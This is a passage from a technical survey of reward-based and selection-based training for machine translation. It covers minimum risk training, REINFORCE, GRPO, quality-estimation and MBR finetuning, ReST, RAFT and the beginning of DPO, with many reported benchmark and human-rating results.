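For Chinese–English, training on scored samples raised BLEU by 5.23 to 7.20 points over maximum likelihood training. The gains were much smaller for the other two language pairs, with BLEU rising from 29.88 to 31.30 for English–French and from 16.45 to 18.02 for English–German. Shen and colleagues suggest that the gains differed because the Chinese–English data had four references for each sentence while the others had only one, and because Chinese differs more from English in structure than French and German do.

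They also compared three losses on the Chinese–English development data. TER measures how much editing is needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. NIST is a variant of BLEU that gives more credit for rarer word sequences.

| Training | BLEU | TER | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| MRT with BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| MRT with TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
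| MRT with NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

Training with TER brought TER down by seven points but left BLEU slightly lower and NIST much lower. Training with BLEU improved all three metrics and gave the best TER score. This may be because the losses apply to single sentences, while the evaluation adds up counts over the whole test set.

All three metrics compare words with a reference, so the human comparison matters more. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred MRT for 54% of the sentences and maximum likelihood for 22%, and the other's figures were 53% and 25%. The test was small, but both people clearly preferred MRT. In one example, the model trained by maximum likelihood translated the Chinese for "two Senate foreign policy assistants" as "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", and the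 model trained with MRT avoided this error.

### One candidate or several

Ranzato and colleagues had already trained a translation model on BLEU with a method called MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce). It combines maximum likelihood with REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. REINFORCE samples an output and changes the parameters in the direction

reward × ∇ log P(y)

MIXER draws one candidate per source sentence, while MRT draws many and compares them. BLEU scores are never negative, so plain REINFORCE with BLEU as the reward makes every sampled translation more probable, and increases the probability of good ones more. With a single candidate, MRT would not update the model, because the candidate's loss would equal the average.

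A common remedy for REINFORCE is to subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of recent samples. Translations that score below the baseline then become less probable. But recent samples mostly come from other source sentences, which may be easier or harder to translate. Suppose the recent average is 0.35 BLEU and the best translation the model can find for a difficult sentence scores 0.25. REINFORCE would make that translation less probable, while MRT would make it more probable because it scores higher than the other candidates for the same sentence. Shen and colleagues found that BLEU rose steadily as they increased the number of candidates towards 100, which supports using several.

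In 2018, Sergey Edunov and colleagues trained a neural network with losses that earlier researchers had used for linear models. Some of these losses require the model to score a better candidate above a worse one by a margin, much as MIRA does, and another is the expected loss that MRT minimises. They left the reference out of the candidate list because training towards it can do harm, as it did in Liang and colleagues' statistical system. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) reports that minimising the expected loss raised Edunov and colleagues' German–English BLEU score from 32.2 to 32.8, a far smaller gain than the Chinese–English one.

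Wang and Sennrich repeated the experiment with a stronger model, a Transformer, and only four candidates per sentence. BLEU rose from 34.7 to 35.2. Later work on familiar kinds of text typically finds gains of about half a point, and gains this small could be caused by something other than the reward.

### Does the reward matter?

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) makes three criticisms, one of the MRT objective and two of what training on rewards achieves in practice.

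First, MRT does not maximise the expected reward. Q measures each candidate only against others in the same sample, so it does not reflect probability that moves to or from translations outside the sample. Choshen and colleagues prove that MRT does not maximise the expected reward using an invented model with one parameter, θ, and three outputs.

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
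| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which is highest at θ = 0.25. MRT with samples of two outputs settles at about θ = 0.295. The proof is correct, but in this example the bias lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5605. The example shows that the bias exists but gives little indication of its size in a real translation model.

The second criticism comes from an experiment in which Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English Transformer with REINFORCE, using one sample at a time and rewards derived from BLEU. The BLEU score on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, which contains no information about quality, and the score rose to 30.72.

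They suspect that both gains come from what they call the peakiness effect, in which training concentrates the distribution on tokens that were already probable. When the reward is constant, each sampled token becomes more probable. These changes cancel out when averaged over all possible samples, but a single step usually raises the probability of a token that was already among the most probable, because those are the tokens usually sampled. In their translation experiment with BLEU rewards, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

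The third criticism is that training can rarely promote an output that the model ranks low, because the model hardly ever samples it. Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single token with a vocabulary of 30,715 and starting probabilities from a real translation model. The correct token had a reward of 2, the ten tokens that started out most probable had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. If the correct token started in second place, REINFORCE moved it to first. If it started in third or fourth place, 100,000 steps were not enough, and from lower ranks its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. MRT, simulated with samples of 20, also moved the correct token to first from second place but had difficulty doing so from third. In the real model, when the reference's token was not ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

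Choshen and colleagues conclude that training on scored samples mostly reorders the model's top few choices, which reranking could do more easily. In one way, learning is harder in their simulation than in real training, because each choice of token has its own parameters. In a real network, all contexts share parameters, so what the model learns from one sentence can change its choices in another.

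The experiment with constant rewards is also weaker evidence about MRT than about REINFORCE. The MRT gradient is zero when all candidates have the same loss, so a constant reward cannot produce a gain under MRT. Choshen and colleagues did not train a full translation model with MRT, and in their simulation it increased peakiness only slightly.

### Training in a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the earlier experiment had left the model little to learn, because the rewards came from the same kind of data as the original training. They tested two German–English models on transcribed talks. One had been trained on talks by maximum likelihood, and the other on the general WMT 2015 training data. They then trained both models further on talks, with BLEU as the reward. They used reference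 translations to calculate the reward but did not show them to the models.

| Further training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in the top token's probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| MRT, five candidates | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
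| Maximum likelihood on the references | – | 29.38 | 25% |

In the new domain, MRT gained 6.73 points and the constant reward gained nothing. The constant reward made translations worse at the normal learning rate and added only about 0.1 BLEU at a tenth of that rate. Peakiness doesn't explain the gains, because the constant reward raised the top token's probability the most, while training on the references raised it the least and produced the highest BLEU score.

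The table also shows how much it helps to lower the probability of bad translations. Subtracting the running average added almost two points to REINFORCE, and MRT, which compares candidates for the same sentence, added another 2.5. But MRT also uses five candidates where REINFORCE uses one, so the table doesn't show how much of the second gain comes from comparing candidates and how much from sampling more of them.

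On familiar text, these results agree with those of Choshen and colleagues more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. The best method gained only 0.56 BLEU, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept that rewards add little on data the model has already learned from. They did find that sampling at a higher temperature moved more of the references' tokens out of the lowest ranks, so low-ranked tokens can rise. But the higher temperature did not raise BLEU in the new domain, where BLEU was 21.58 at a temperature of 1.2 and 23.82 at 0.8.

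In the reply, maximum likelihood also remains the better method when references are available, since MRT achieved about three quarters of the gain from training on them directly. MRT would be useful in practice when someone can score translations but nobody has written references. The experiment only simulates this by hiding the references from the model.

MRT can also help on kinds of text that the model has not trained on. Wang and Sennrich trained a German–English model only on medical texts and tested it on software texts, laws, the Koran and subtitles. MRT raised the average BLEU score in these unfamiliar domains from 11.2 to 12.0 and barely changed the score on medical text (58.9 to 58.8). Human annotators found hallucinations in 33% of the translations from the unfamiliar domains before MRT and 26% after. The model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass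 it" before MRT and as "We have found it" after.

Wang and Sennrich trace the hallucinations to exposure bias. They compared the probabilities each model assigned, token by token, to the correct translation of an unfamiliar sentence and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The maximum likelihood model gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a wrong start would carry little further penalty. MRT widened the difference at the later positions. It also made the model less sensitive to beam size. When they increased the beam from 4 to 50, BLEU fell by 1.8 points with maximum likelihood and by 1.1 with MRT.

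### GRPO for translation

Researchers returned to this kind of training with large language models. Most recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each input and makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. As with MRT, the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same.

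Developers usually train on scored samples after supervised finetuning, which means training a pretrained model on human translations by maximum likelihood. Finetuned models have concentrated distributions, so the problem that Choshen and colleagues described remains. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that standard GRPO ran into low entropy and vanishing gradients at this stage, so its developers used a variant called DAPO instead. They also found that GRPO generalised poorly when the training instructions followed a few narrow templates.

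Han, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, dealt with this by selecting the training sentences. They sampled eight translations for each of 263,982 inputs and kept the 31,572 inputs (12%) whose rewards varied enough and were neither very low nor very high on average. The reward was the average of the QE scores from CometKiwi and XCOMET, a related metric that can work with or without a reference. A translation in the wrong language received zero.

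They trained models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters on translation between 46 languages. They made the final models by averaging the parameters from before and after GRPO. On a test set translated from English, the final models scored 2.59 to 2.87 points higher on XCOMET than the finetuned models they started from. On another test set with references, XCOMET scores that also used the references rose by 1.17 points on average, while spBLEU, a version of BLEU for many languages, fell by 1.21.

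Both learned metrics also served as the reward, so their rise shows that the optimisation worked but is weak evidence of better translations. The fall in spBLEU is also hard to interpret, because it may only reflect good paraphrases. Without parameter averaging, the fall would have been about 4.8 points. Only human ratings could show whether readers would prefer the new translations, and Han and colleagues report none in their main results.

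*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained language models on scored samples without supervised finetuning first. It found that the choice of metric moves translations towards either the reference's wording, when the reward counts words, or its meaning. This fits earlier results with BLEU, TER and NIST.

Tencent also used GRPO as one stage in training two released translation models, described in its *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025). A language model scored translations for accuracy, fluency, consistency, cultural fit and readability. In human ratings from 0 to 4 for Chinese and English, the smaller model averaged 2.74, and five commercial translation services scored between 2.34 and 2.69. The finished model had also gone through pretraining on translation data, supervised finetuning and distillation from a larger model, so these ratings can't show how much GRPO contributed.

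### Comparisons with other training on the same sentences

A fairer test trains another method on the same source sentences. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) does this with NLLB-200, a multilingual model that covers some 200 languages, including many with little training data. The model translates an English sentence into another language and back. The reward is the chrF++ score of the back-translation against the original English, so the method needs no reference translations. The comparison method starts from the same round trips but trains the model by maximum likelihood to reproduce the original sentence.

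GRPO did better than maximum likelihood in all six languages and at both model sizes. With 600 million parameters, the average chrF++ score for translation out of English was 33.5 before training, 35.2 after maximum likelihood on the round trips and 36.5 after GRPO. With 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were 35.5, 37.2 and 38.2. Familiarity with the new sentences therefore accounts for part of the gain, and the reward adds to it.

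The advantage over back-translation, an older and widely used method, is less clear. Back-translation starts with real text in the other language, has the model translate it into English, and trains on the resulting pairs. It averaged 36.2 with the smaller model and 38.4 with the larger, so each method scored higher with one of the two models. GRPO was better for Central Aymara, Wolof and Dyula, and back-translation was better for Russian and Bhojpuri. Unlike back-translation, the round trip needs only English text.

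Attia and Fikri also compared rewards. Training with BLEU alone raised chrF++ by 1.60 points on average, and training with chrF++ raised it by 2.47. Part of this difference is expected, because chrF++ was also the evaluation metric. But chrF++ also has a practical advantage for these languages, because it counts matching parts of words. A weak model's translations contain few exact matches of word sequences, so most candidates get similar BLEU scores.

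Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, compared GRPO with supervised finetuning by training NLLB-200 on about 1,000 English sentences. For GRPO, they used only the English sentences and rewarded each candidate with the average of its CometKiwi and LaBSE scores. LaBSE measures how close in meaning two sentences in different languages are. For supervised finetuning, they added human translations of the same sentences. The table gives the chrF++ gains for the 600-million-parameter model after one or three passes through the data with supervised finetuning and three passes with GRPO.

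| Target language | Starting score | Supervised, one pass | Supervised, three passes | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 16.60 | 3.74 | 5.67 | 5.07 |
| Tibetan | 23.37 | 1.43 | 2.85 | 3.01 |
| Basque | 52.69 | 1.10 | 2.48 | 2.93 |
| Simplified Chinese | 24.59 | 2.29 | 2.88 | 2.28 |
| Bengali | 49.84 | 1.07 | 2.15 | 1.99 |
| Swahili | 60.33 | 1.18 | 2.70 | 1.88 |
| Yoruba | 24.28 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 0.97 |
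| Turkish | 56.49 | 0.68 | 1.80 | 0.95 |
| Japanese | 29.31 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| Czech | 55.13 | 0.17 | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| Belarusian | 41.75 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Polish | 48.31 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 54.72 | 0.41 | 1.27 | 0.10 |

GRPO gained 1.67 points on average, compared with 1.13 for one pass of supervised finetuning and 2.08 for three. It beat three passes only in Basque, Tibetan and Belarusian. The result is respectable given that GRPO used no human translations of the training sentences, although CometKiwi and LaBSE were trained on human ratings and large amounts of translated text. Differences of a few tenths of a point may not mean much, because another table in the same paper gives several different starting scores and gains for the same model.

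Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found that supervised finetuning and GRPO performed about equally with 500 sentences in the two languages they examined, and that neither helped significantly with 250 or fewer. For Yoruba, the methods ranked in the opposite order on another metric, COMET. Supervised finetuning lowered the score by 0.022, and GRPO raised it by 0.004.

### Which languages gain

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that GRPO tends to help most where the model is weakest, but their own figures don't support this well. Their conclusion implies a negative correlation between starting score and gain. For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the correlation was +0.28 over all 13 languages, which is not significant. Without Traditional Chinese, it was +0.67, meaning that languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. For example, Yoruba started at 24.5 and gained 0.12,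 while Swahili started at 59.0 and gained 2.30.

Traditional Chinese is an exception because NLLB-200 confuses it with Simplified Chinese and mixes the two scripts. Much of its large gain may come from writing the right characters more often, a narrower improvement than translating better. The languages ranked similarly by gain when the researchers translated from Spanish into seven of them. Traditional Chinese again gained most, and Arabic again gained almost nothing.

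The reward works better in some languages than in others. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues prepared six translations of each sentence, ranging from the reference to nonsense, and checked whether the scores followed that order. CometKiwi did well for most languages, but its scores had almost no correlation with quality for Tibetan (−0.12, where −1 would be perfect). LaBSE's correlation for Tibetan was −0.89, so the combined reward was still usable. The combined score followed the quality order best for Arabic, but the smaller model gained least in that language, so an accurate reward did not guarantee improvement.

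Such training can also break down, as it did for Tibetan. GRPO divides differences in reward by their spread within the group. As the candidates become alike, the spread approaches zero, and dividing by it turns tiny differences into large updates. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the Tibetan chrF++ score fell below 2, although an earlier version from the same run had improved by 2.47 points. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues therefore treat regular testing on separate data and keeping the best version as necessary parts of the method.

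Bilingual speakers also compared translations from before and after GRPO, with one annotator and 50 sentences per language. For Traditional Chinese, the annotator preferred the new translation for 68% of the sentences and the old one for 8%. The annotators for the other three languages had no significant preference. The Turkish annotator chose each version equally often, and the Bengali annotator preferred the old translation slightly more often (31% against 20%), even though chrF++ had risen by almost two points.

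## What is gained by training on the selected translation?

MBR decoding and reranking generate and score candidates for every sentence a user submits. Minimum risk training and GRPO avoid this, but they sample and score candidates throughout training. In a simpler approach, Finkelstein and colleagues selected translations once for a fixed set of sentences, then trained a model on them as if a person had written them. They call this MBR finetuning or QE finetuning, depending on the selection method.

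### Select once, then train as usual

The method has five steps:

1. The developers collect source sentences. These need no human translations.
2. A model, called the teacher, generates 256 candidates for each sentence by epsilon sampling.
3. MBR decoding with BLEURT, or reranking with MetricX-QE, picks one candidate per sentence.
4. Another model, the student, trains on the chosen translations by maximum likelihood.
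5. The finished student translates with ordinary beam search.

If the student starts out as a copy of the teacher, this is self-training. If the teacher is a different model, it is distillation.

The third step takes most of the computation. For each source sentence, MBR scoring took 7.65 minutes on one of Google's AI chips, while QE scoring took 4.2 seconds on an older chip. But developers do this scoring only once, and afterwards the student needs no more computation to translate than it did before.

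Finkelstein and colleagues first tested self-training from English to German. They trained a base model with 375 million parameters on 89.4 million sentence pairs. For finetuning, they used 30,426 sentences from old WMT test sets. These sentences come with human translations, so the researchers could compare the results of training on different translations of the same sentences. They mainly evaluated with the 2020 version of COMET, which neither selection method used.

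| English–German system | COMET (2020) |
|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 57.79 |
| Base model, QE reranking | 59.21 |
| Base model, MBR decoding | 59.35 |
| Finetuned on its own beam search output | 57.08 |
| Finetuned on its own MBR output | 58.02 |
| Finetuned on its own QE-reranked output | 59.63 |
| Finetuned on human references | 60.95 |

With beam search alone, the QE-finetuned model scored slightly higher than the slow reranking procedure it had learned from. MBR finetuning worked much less well. MBR decoding had gained 1.56 points over beam search, but the MBR-finetuned model gained only 0.23, which is not significant. Human references were still the best training data, and training on 5,000 of them worked about as well as training on 30,000 QE-selected translations.

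QE finetuning beat training on references in the other two language directions. From German to English, the base model scored 51.77, MBR finetuning 53.31, training on references 54.15 and QE finetuning 55.10. For English to Japanese, only 1,000 sentences had references. Training on those references raised the score from 47.04 to 50.96, and QE finetuning on the same sentences raised it to 51.39. Since QE finetuning needs no references, the researchers could also use 200,000 English sentences from the web, which brought the score to 53.73. Training on the references first and then on the web sentences brought it to 56.69.

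Professional translators rated five of the English–German systems with MQM, where lower scores are better. Two of the five were finetuned first on reference translations and then, with QE finetuning, on 200,000 web sentences translated either by the model itself or by PaLM-2 Bison, Google's large language model.

| System | COMET (2020) | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 57.79 | 1.422 |
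| Base model, QE reranking | 59.21 | 1.289 |
| Finetuned on references | 60.95 | 1.183 |
| References, then its own QE-selected output | 61.11 | 1.099 |
| References, then PaLM-2's QE-selected output | 62.35 | 1.085 |

The systems rank in the same order on COMET and MQM, but the two measures differ on the size of the gains. Self-training after training on the references added an insignificant 0.16 points of COMET but lowered the MQM score by 0.084. Replacing the model's own translations with PaLM-2's added 1.24 points of COMET but lowered the MQM score by only 0.014. The translators did not rate any MBR-finetuned system, so the evidence for MBR finetuning here comes entirely from automatic metrics.

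### Where the new information comes from

It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on its own output. Suppose that S(y) is the probability that translation y ends up in the training set. At the start of training, the average update goes in the direction

Σ S(y) × ∇ log P(y)

If the training set consists of random samples from the model, S(y) equals P(y), and the sum becomes Σ ∇P(y). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Training on unselected samples therefore changes nothing on average. Subtracting this zero from the general formula gives

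Σ (S(y) − P(y)) × ∇ log P(y)

Training makes a translation more probable if it is selected more often than the model generates it, and less probable otherwise. Rejected candidates are not in the training set, so they lose probability only because the chosen ones gain it.

The earlier example had three candidates, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the QE metric scored C highest. The highest-scoring of eight samples from the model is C about 90% of the time, B about 10% and A almost never.

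| Training data | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam search output (always A) | +0.60 | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| MBR output from many samples (B) | −0.40 | +0.65 | −0.25 |
| QE-selected output from eight samples | −0.40 | −0.25 | +0.65 |

Training on beam search output makes the model more confident in the translation it already preferred, whether or not it is right. QE selection adds new information, because the metric's preference for C reflects human ratings that the translation model was not trained on. MBR decoding only compares the candidates with each other, so MBR self-training mostly teaches the model to produce in one pass a translation that was already in its distribution.

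Selecting a translation conveys little information, at most eight bits per sentence when choosing from 256 candidates (2⁸ = 256). Finkelstein and colleagues found that selecting from 256 candidates did not produce a better student than selecting from 32. A list of 32 random samples already has a 97% chance of including one from the top tenth by metric score.

### Separating selection from self-training

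Comparing QE finetuning with finetuning on beam search output shows the effect of selection, because both use the same source sentences, model and loss. QE finetuning raised the score by 1.84 points, while finetuning on beam search output lowered it by 0.71. Familiarity with the new sentences and extra training steps therefore can't explain the gain. In a similar comparison that started from the model trained on references and used 200,000 web sentences, finetuning on the model's own MBR output raised the score by 0.54 points, while finetuning on beam search output lowered it by 0.89.

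Beam search output also differs from the selected translations because it was never part of the random sample. Training on random candidates from the same list would give a cleaner comparison. Wang, Briakou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Don't Throw Away Data*, with small and large versions of PaLM-2. Training on random samples from the teacher, even up to 40 per sentence, produced a student about as good as training on beam search output did. Training on translations chosen by MBR decoding produced a clearly better one.

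Wang and colleagues also trained the student on the n candidates with the highest expected utility, weighted equally, instead of only the winner. Their smallest English–German student, learning from the smallest teacher, scored 0.654 on BLEURT when trained on beam search output, 0.681 with the MBR winner and 0.702 with the top 40 candidates. A larger student gained little from candidates beyond the top five. The researchers also used BLEURT to select the candidates, which probably exaggerates these gains, though they report that the main findings hold with other metrics. They treated all the candidates they kept as good examples, whereas Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, train on pairs of better and worse candidates from the same kind of ranking.

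### A stronger teacher

An external teacher adds its own knowledge of translation. Finkelstein and colleagues finetuned PaLM-2 Bison on the English–German references and used it to translate the 200,000 web sentences. The table compares the students' COMET scores with those from self-training on the same sentences. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which is equivalent to beam search with a beam size of one.

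| Translations used for finetuning | Starting from the base model | Starting from the model trained on references |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.79 | 60.95 |
| Own beam search output | – | 60.06 |
| Own QE-selected output | 60.49 | 61.11 |
| Own MBR output | 59.94 | 61.49 |
| PaLM-2, greedy decoding | – | 61.61 |
| PaLM-2, QE-selected | 62.34 | 62.35 |
| PaLM-2, MBR | 63.51 | 63.62 |

Most of the improvement still came from selection. Training on PaLM-2's greedy translations added 0.66 points over the model trained on references, and training on its MBR translations added another 2.01. The best student also beat the winner of the 2022 WMT competition, which scored 63.26.

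The student that started from the base model scored 63.51 without training on any references, 2.56 points more than the model trained on them. But the student had 200,000 sentences while the other model had about 30,000, and the student's teacher had learned from those same references, so the result doesn't show that machine translations are better training data than human ones.

For English to Japanese, training on PaLM-2's QE-selected translations raised the base model's score from 47.04 to 60.63. Training on references first made almost no difference (60.58). The student was still far behind its teacher, which scored 70.25 with greedy decoding.

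### When consensus helps

MBR finetuning beat QE finetuning by more than a point when PaLM-2 was the teacher, but trailed it by 1.61 points in the first self-training experiment. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on the quality of the pseudo-references. PaLM-2's samples are good enough to stand in for human translations, but the small model's samples are so far from what a translator would write that agreement with them is a poor guide to translation quality.

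This is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that MBR decoding with a small model can make translations worse. But it does not explain everything, because the two methods scored almost the same when the base model used them for decoding (59.35 and 59.21). On this metric, the MBR translations were no worse as training data. With PaLM-2, QE reranking lowered the model's own score from 63.23 to 60.86, yet its QE-selected translations produced a better student than its greedy ones. So the score of the training data does not reliably predict the score of the student.

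Which method scores higher in self-training also depends on the source sentences. The researchers took the model trained on references and finetuned it further on 30,000 of its own selected translations. QE finetuning scored higher with sentences from the web (60.62, against 60.06 for MBR finetuning), while MBR finetuning scored higher with sentences from news (60.60 against 59.40). All four scores are below 60.95, the model's score before this second stage, and self-training raised the score only with the full 200,000 sentences.

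PaLM-2 also improved when finetuned on its own translations. In *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*, Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024) had it generate 512 candidates for each of about two million English and German news sentences and selected one with MBR decoding. The original model, prompted with five example translations, scored 84.54 on the 2022 version of COMET for English to German and 85.36 for German to English. Finetuning on the selected translations raised these scores to 85.64 and 86.26. QE finetuning raised them less, but its training data consisted of longer passages instead of single sentences, so the two methods are hard to compare. The researchers did not finetune PaLM-2 on its greedy translations, so some of the gain may come from training on news translations rather than from MBR selection.

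A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. In Wang and colleagues' English–German experiments, the smallest teacher had a BLEURT score of 0.755 and the largest 0.797, but the smallest student scored 0.702 with the smallest teacher and 0.676 with the largest. The student improved slightly more when it learned from a weak teacher first and then a stronger one, while the opposite order was no better than the weak teacher alone.

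The NewsPaLM experiments suggest that selected translations can also be harder to learn from. A new English–German model scored 81.67 when trained only on PaLM-2's greedy translations, but 79.68 when trained only on the selected translations of the same text. For finetuning an existing model, the selected translations were better (82.52 against 81.49). After looking at examples, the researchers suspected that the selected translations are freer and therefore harder for an untrained model. Consistent with this explanation, training on greedy translations first and selected ones second worked better than the reverse.

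### Repeating the process

If a finetuned model is better than its teacher, it could generate new candidates and learn from those. Finkelstein and colleagues tried this with English–German QE finetuning, reusing the same 30,426 sentences. The COMET score fell from 59.63 after the first round to 58.06 after the second, only slightly above the base model's.

Overfitting to the selection metric is an unlikely explanation, because the reference-based version of that metric fell as well, from 81.25 to 80.48. The model may have already learned what it could from those sentences, or its candidates may have become too similar for selection to matter much. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

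In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) alternate between two kinds of step. In a Grow step, the model generates many translations of each training sentence, and a QE version of MetricX scores them. In an Improve step, the model trains on every translation that scores above a threshold. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, with thresholds that rise from 0.7 towards 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each Improve step uses a smaller, higher-scoring part of the same data, so the model can train several times on samples that take a lot of compute to generate. Human translations also stay in the training data if they pass the threshold.

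With a fixed threshold, an easy source sentence may contribute dozens of translations and a hard one none. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried keeping a top percentage of each sentence's candidates and got similar results.

They report these average rewards for German to English, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood on human translations | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, all samples kept | 71.9 |
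| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

Keeping all the samples added one point, and filtering them added almost six more. This agrees with the comparisons above, although here the reward is also the metric used for filtering. PPO is a policy gradient method that samples and scores new outputs throughout training. With a similar amount of data, it gained little reward and its BLEU score fell by nearly eight points, while ReST's did not change.

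Human raters preferred all the ReST models to the model trained only on human translations. But their ranking of the ReST models differed from the metric's, and their ratings were highest after one Grow step, although the reward kept rising with more. So in both experiments, a second round of sampling did not improve translation when it was judged by a measure other than the one used for selection.

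Reward rAnked FineTuning (RAFT) is closer to QE finetuning because it keeps only the best sample for each input. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, developed it for general language models and tested it on a 7-billion-parameter conversational assistant. At each stage, the assistant generates K responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model trained on human preferences selects the best response to each prompt, and the assistant trains on the selected responses. RAFT needs no reward threshold because it uses only the ranking of the responses.

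Here repetition worked for 10 to 18 stages. With 32 responses per prompt, the average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO. Across 100 prompts, human judges preferred RAFT's response 66 times and PPO's 14 times. They preferred RAFT by 44 to 32 over a version of PPO with a weaker KL penalty. Memory limits forced the researchers to train only a small set of added parameters with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model, so the comparison somewhat favours RAFT.

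Two differences may explain why repetition helped RAFT and not QE finetuning. RAFT draws a new batch of prompts at each stage and takes small steps. Its main result is also measured with the reward used for selection, whereas Finkelstein and colleagues evaluated with a different metric. Dong and colleagues chose repetition over very long candidate lists because the benefit of a longer list shrinks quickly. For rewards within a fixed range, they show that the expected gain from choosing the best of K responses grows no faster than the square root of log K. Increasing K from 8 to 32 raises that limit by only 29%.

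Training a 2.7-billion-parameter model on its own best responses raised its reward from −1.23 to 0.21. Training it instead on the best responses of the 7-billion-parameter model raised its reward to 0.74.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a simplified ReST for mathematics and programming, where each output is either right or wrong. It interprets the procedure as expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating which outputs are good and fitting the model to them. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as commonly used in training language models. It also points out that a model may reach a good result by a lucky guess, and that training on such outputs doesn't teach it to succeed reliably.

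### Systems from 2026

Google used QE selection on a large scale to train TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (Google Translate Research Team, 2026, *TranslateGemma Technical Report*). The team generated up to 10,000 training examples per language pair with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. To find source sentences that would benefit from selection, they first had Gemini translate each one twice, once greedily and once by sampling, and kept the sentences where MetricX-QE scored the sample furthest above the greedy translation. They then had Gemini produce 128 translations of each of these sentences and kept the one that MetricX-QE scored highest.

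Professional translators compared the largest TranslateGemma with Gemma 3, the general model it started from, in ten language directions. These are MQM scores:

| Direction | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 |
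| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

Ratings improved in seven directions, stayed about the same in the two into German, and fell for Japanese–English because the model mistranslated more names. On another test set, MetricX scores had improved in all 55 language directions, including English–German. The model's training also included human translations for some languages and a later stage of reinforcement learning that used MetricX-QE as one of its rewards. The ratings therefore show that the full training process usually improves translation, but not how much the selected translations contributed.

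Other developers now use language models both to generate translations and to select them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia used Gemma 4 to produce translated training data in twelve languages. The same model translates each text, scores the translation from 0 to 100, and rewrites it if the score is below 75. Rewritten translations must pass the same check. The report warns that a model may favour its own translations when it judges them. It may also miss errors for the same reasons it made them, which is less likely with a separate metric trained on human ratings.

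## What is gained by also training against rejected translations?

Finetuning a model on the best of 256 candidates makes no direct use of the other 255. Preference training uses at least one of them. It trains the model on preference pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected translation of the same sentence, to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Researchers had already trained statistical systems this way, using hope and fear candidates and pairwise ranking. For large language models, the best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

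### The DPO loss

DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training. Papers call this copy the reference model, but it has nothing to do with human reference translations. If P is the model in training, P₀ the frozen copy, y₊ the preferred translation and y₋ the rejected one, the margin is

M = β × [log(P(y₊) / P₀(y₊)) − log(P(y₋) / P₀(y₋))]

and the loss is

log(1 + exp(−M))

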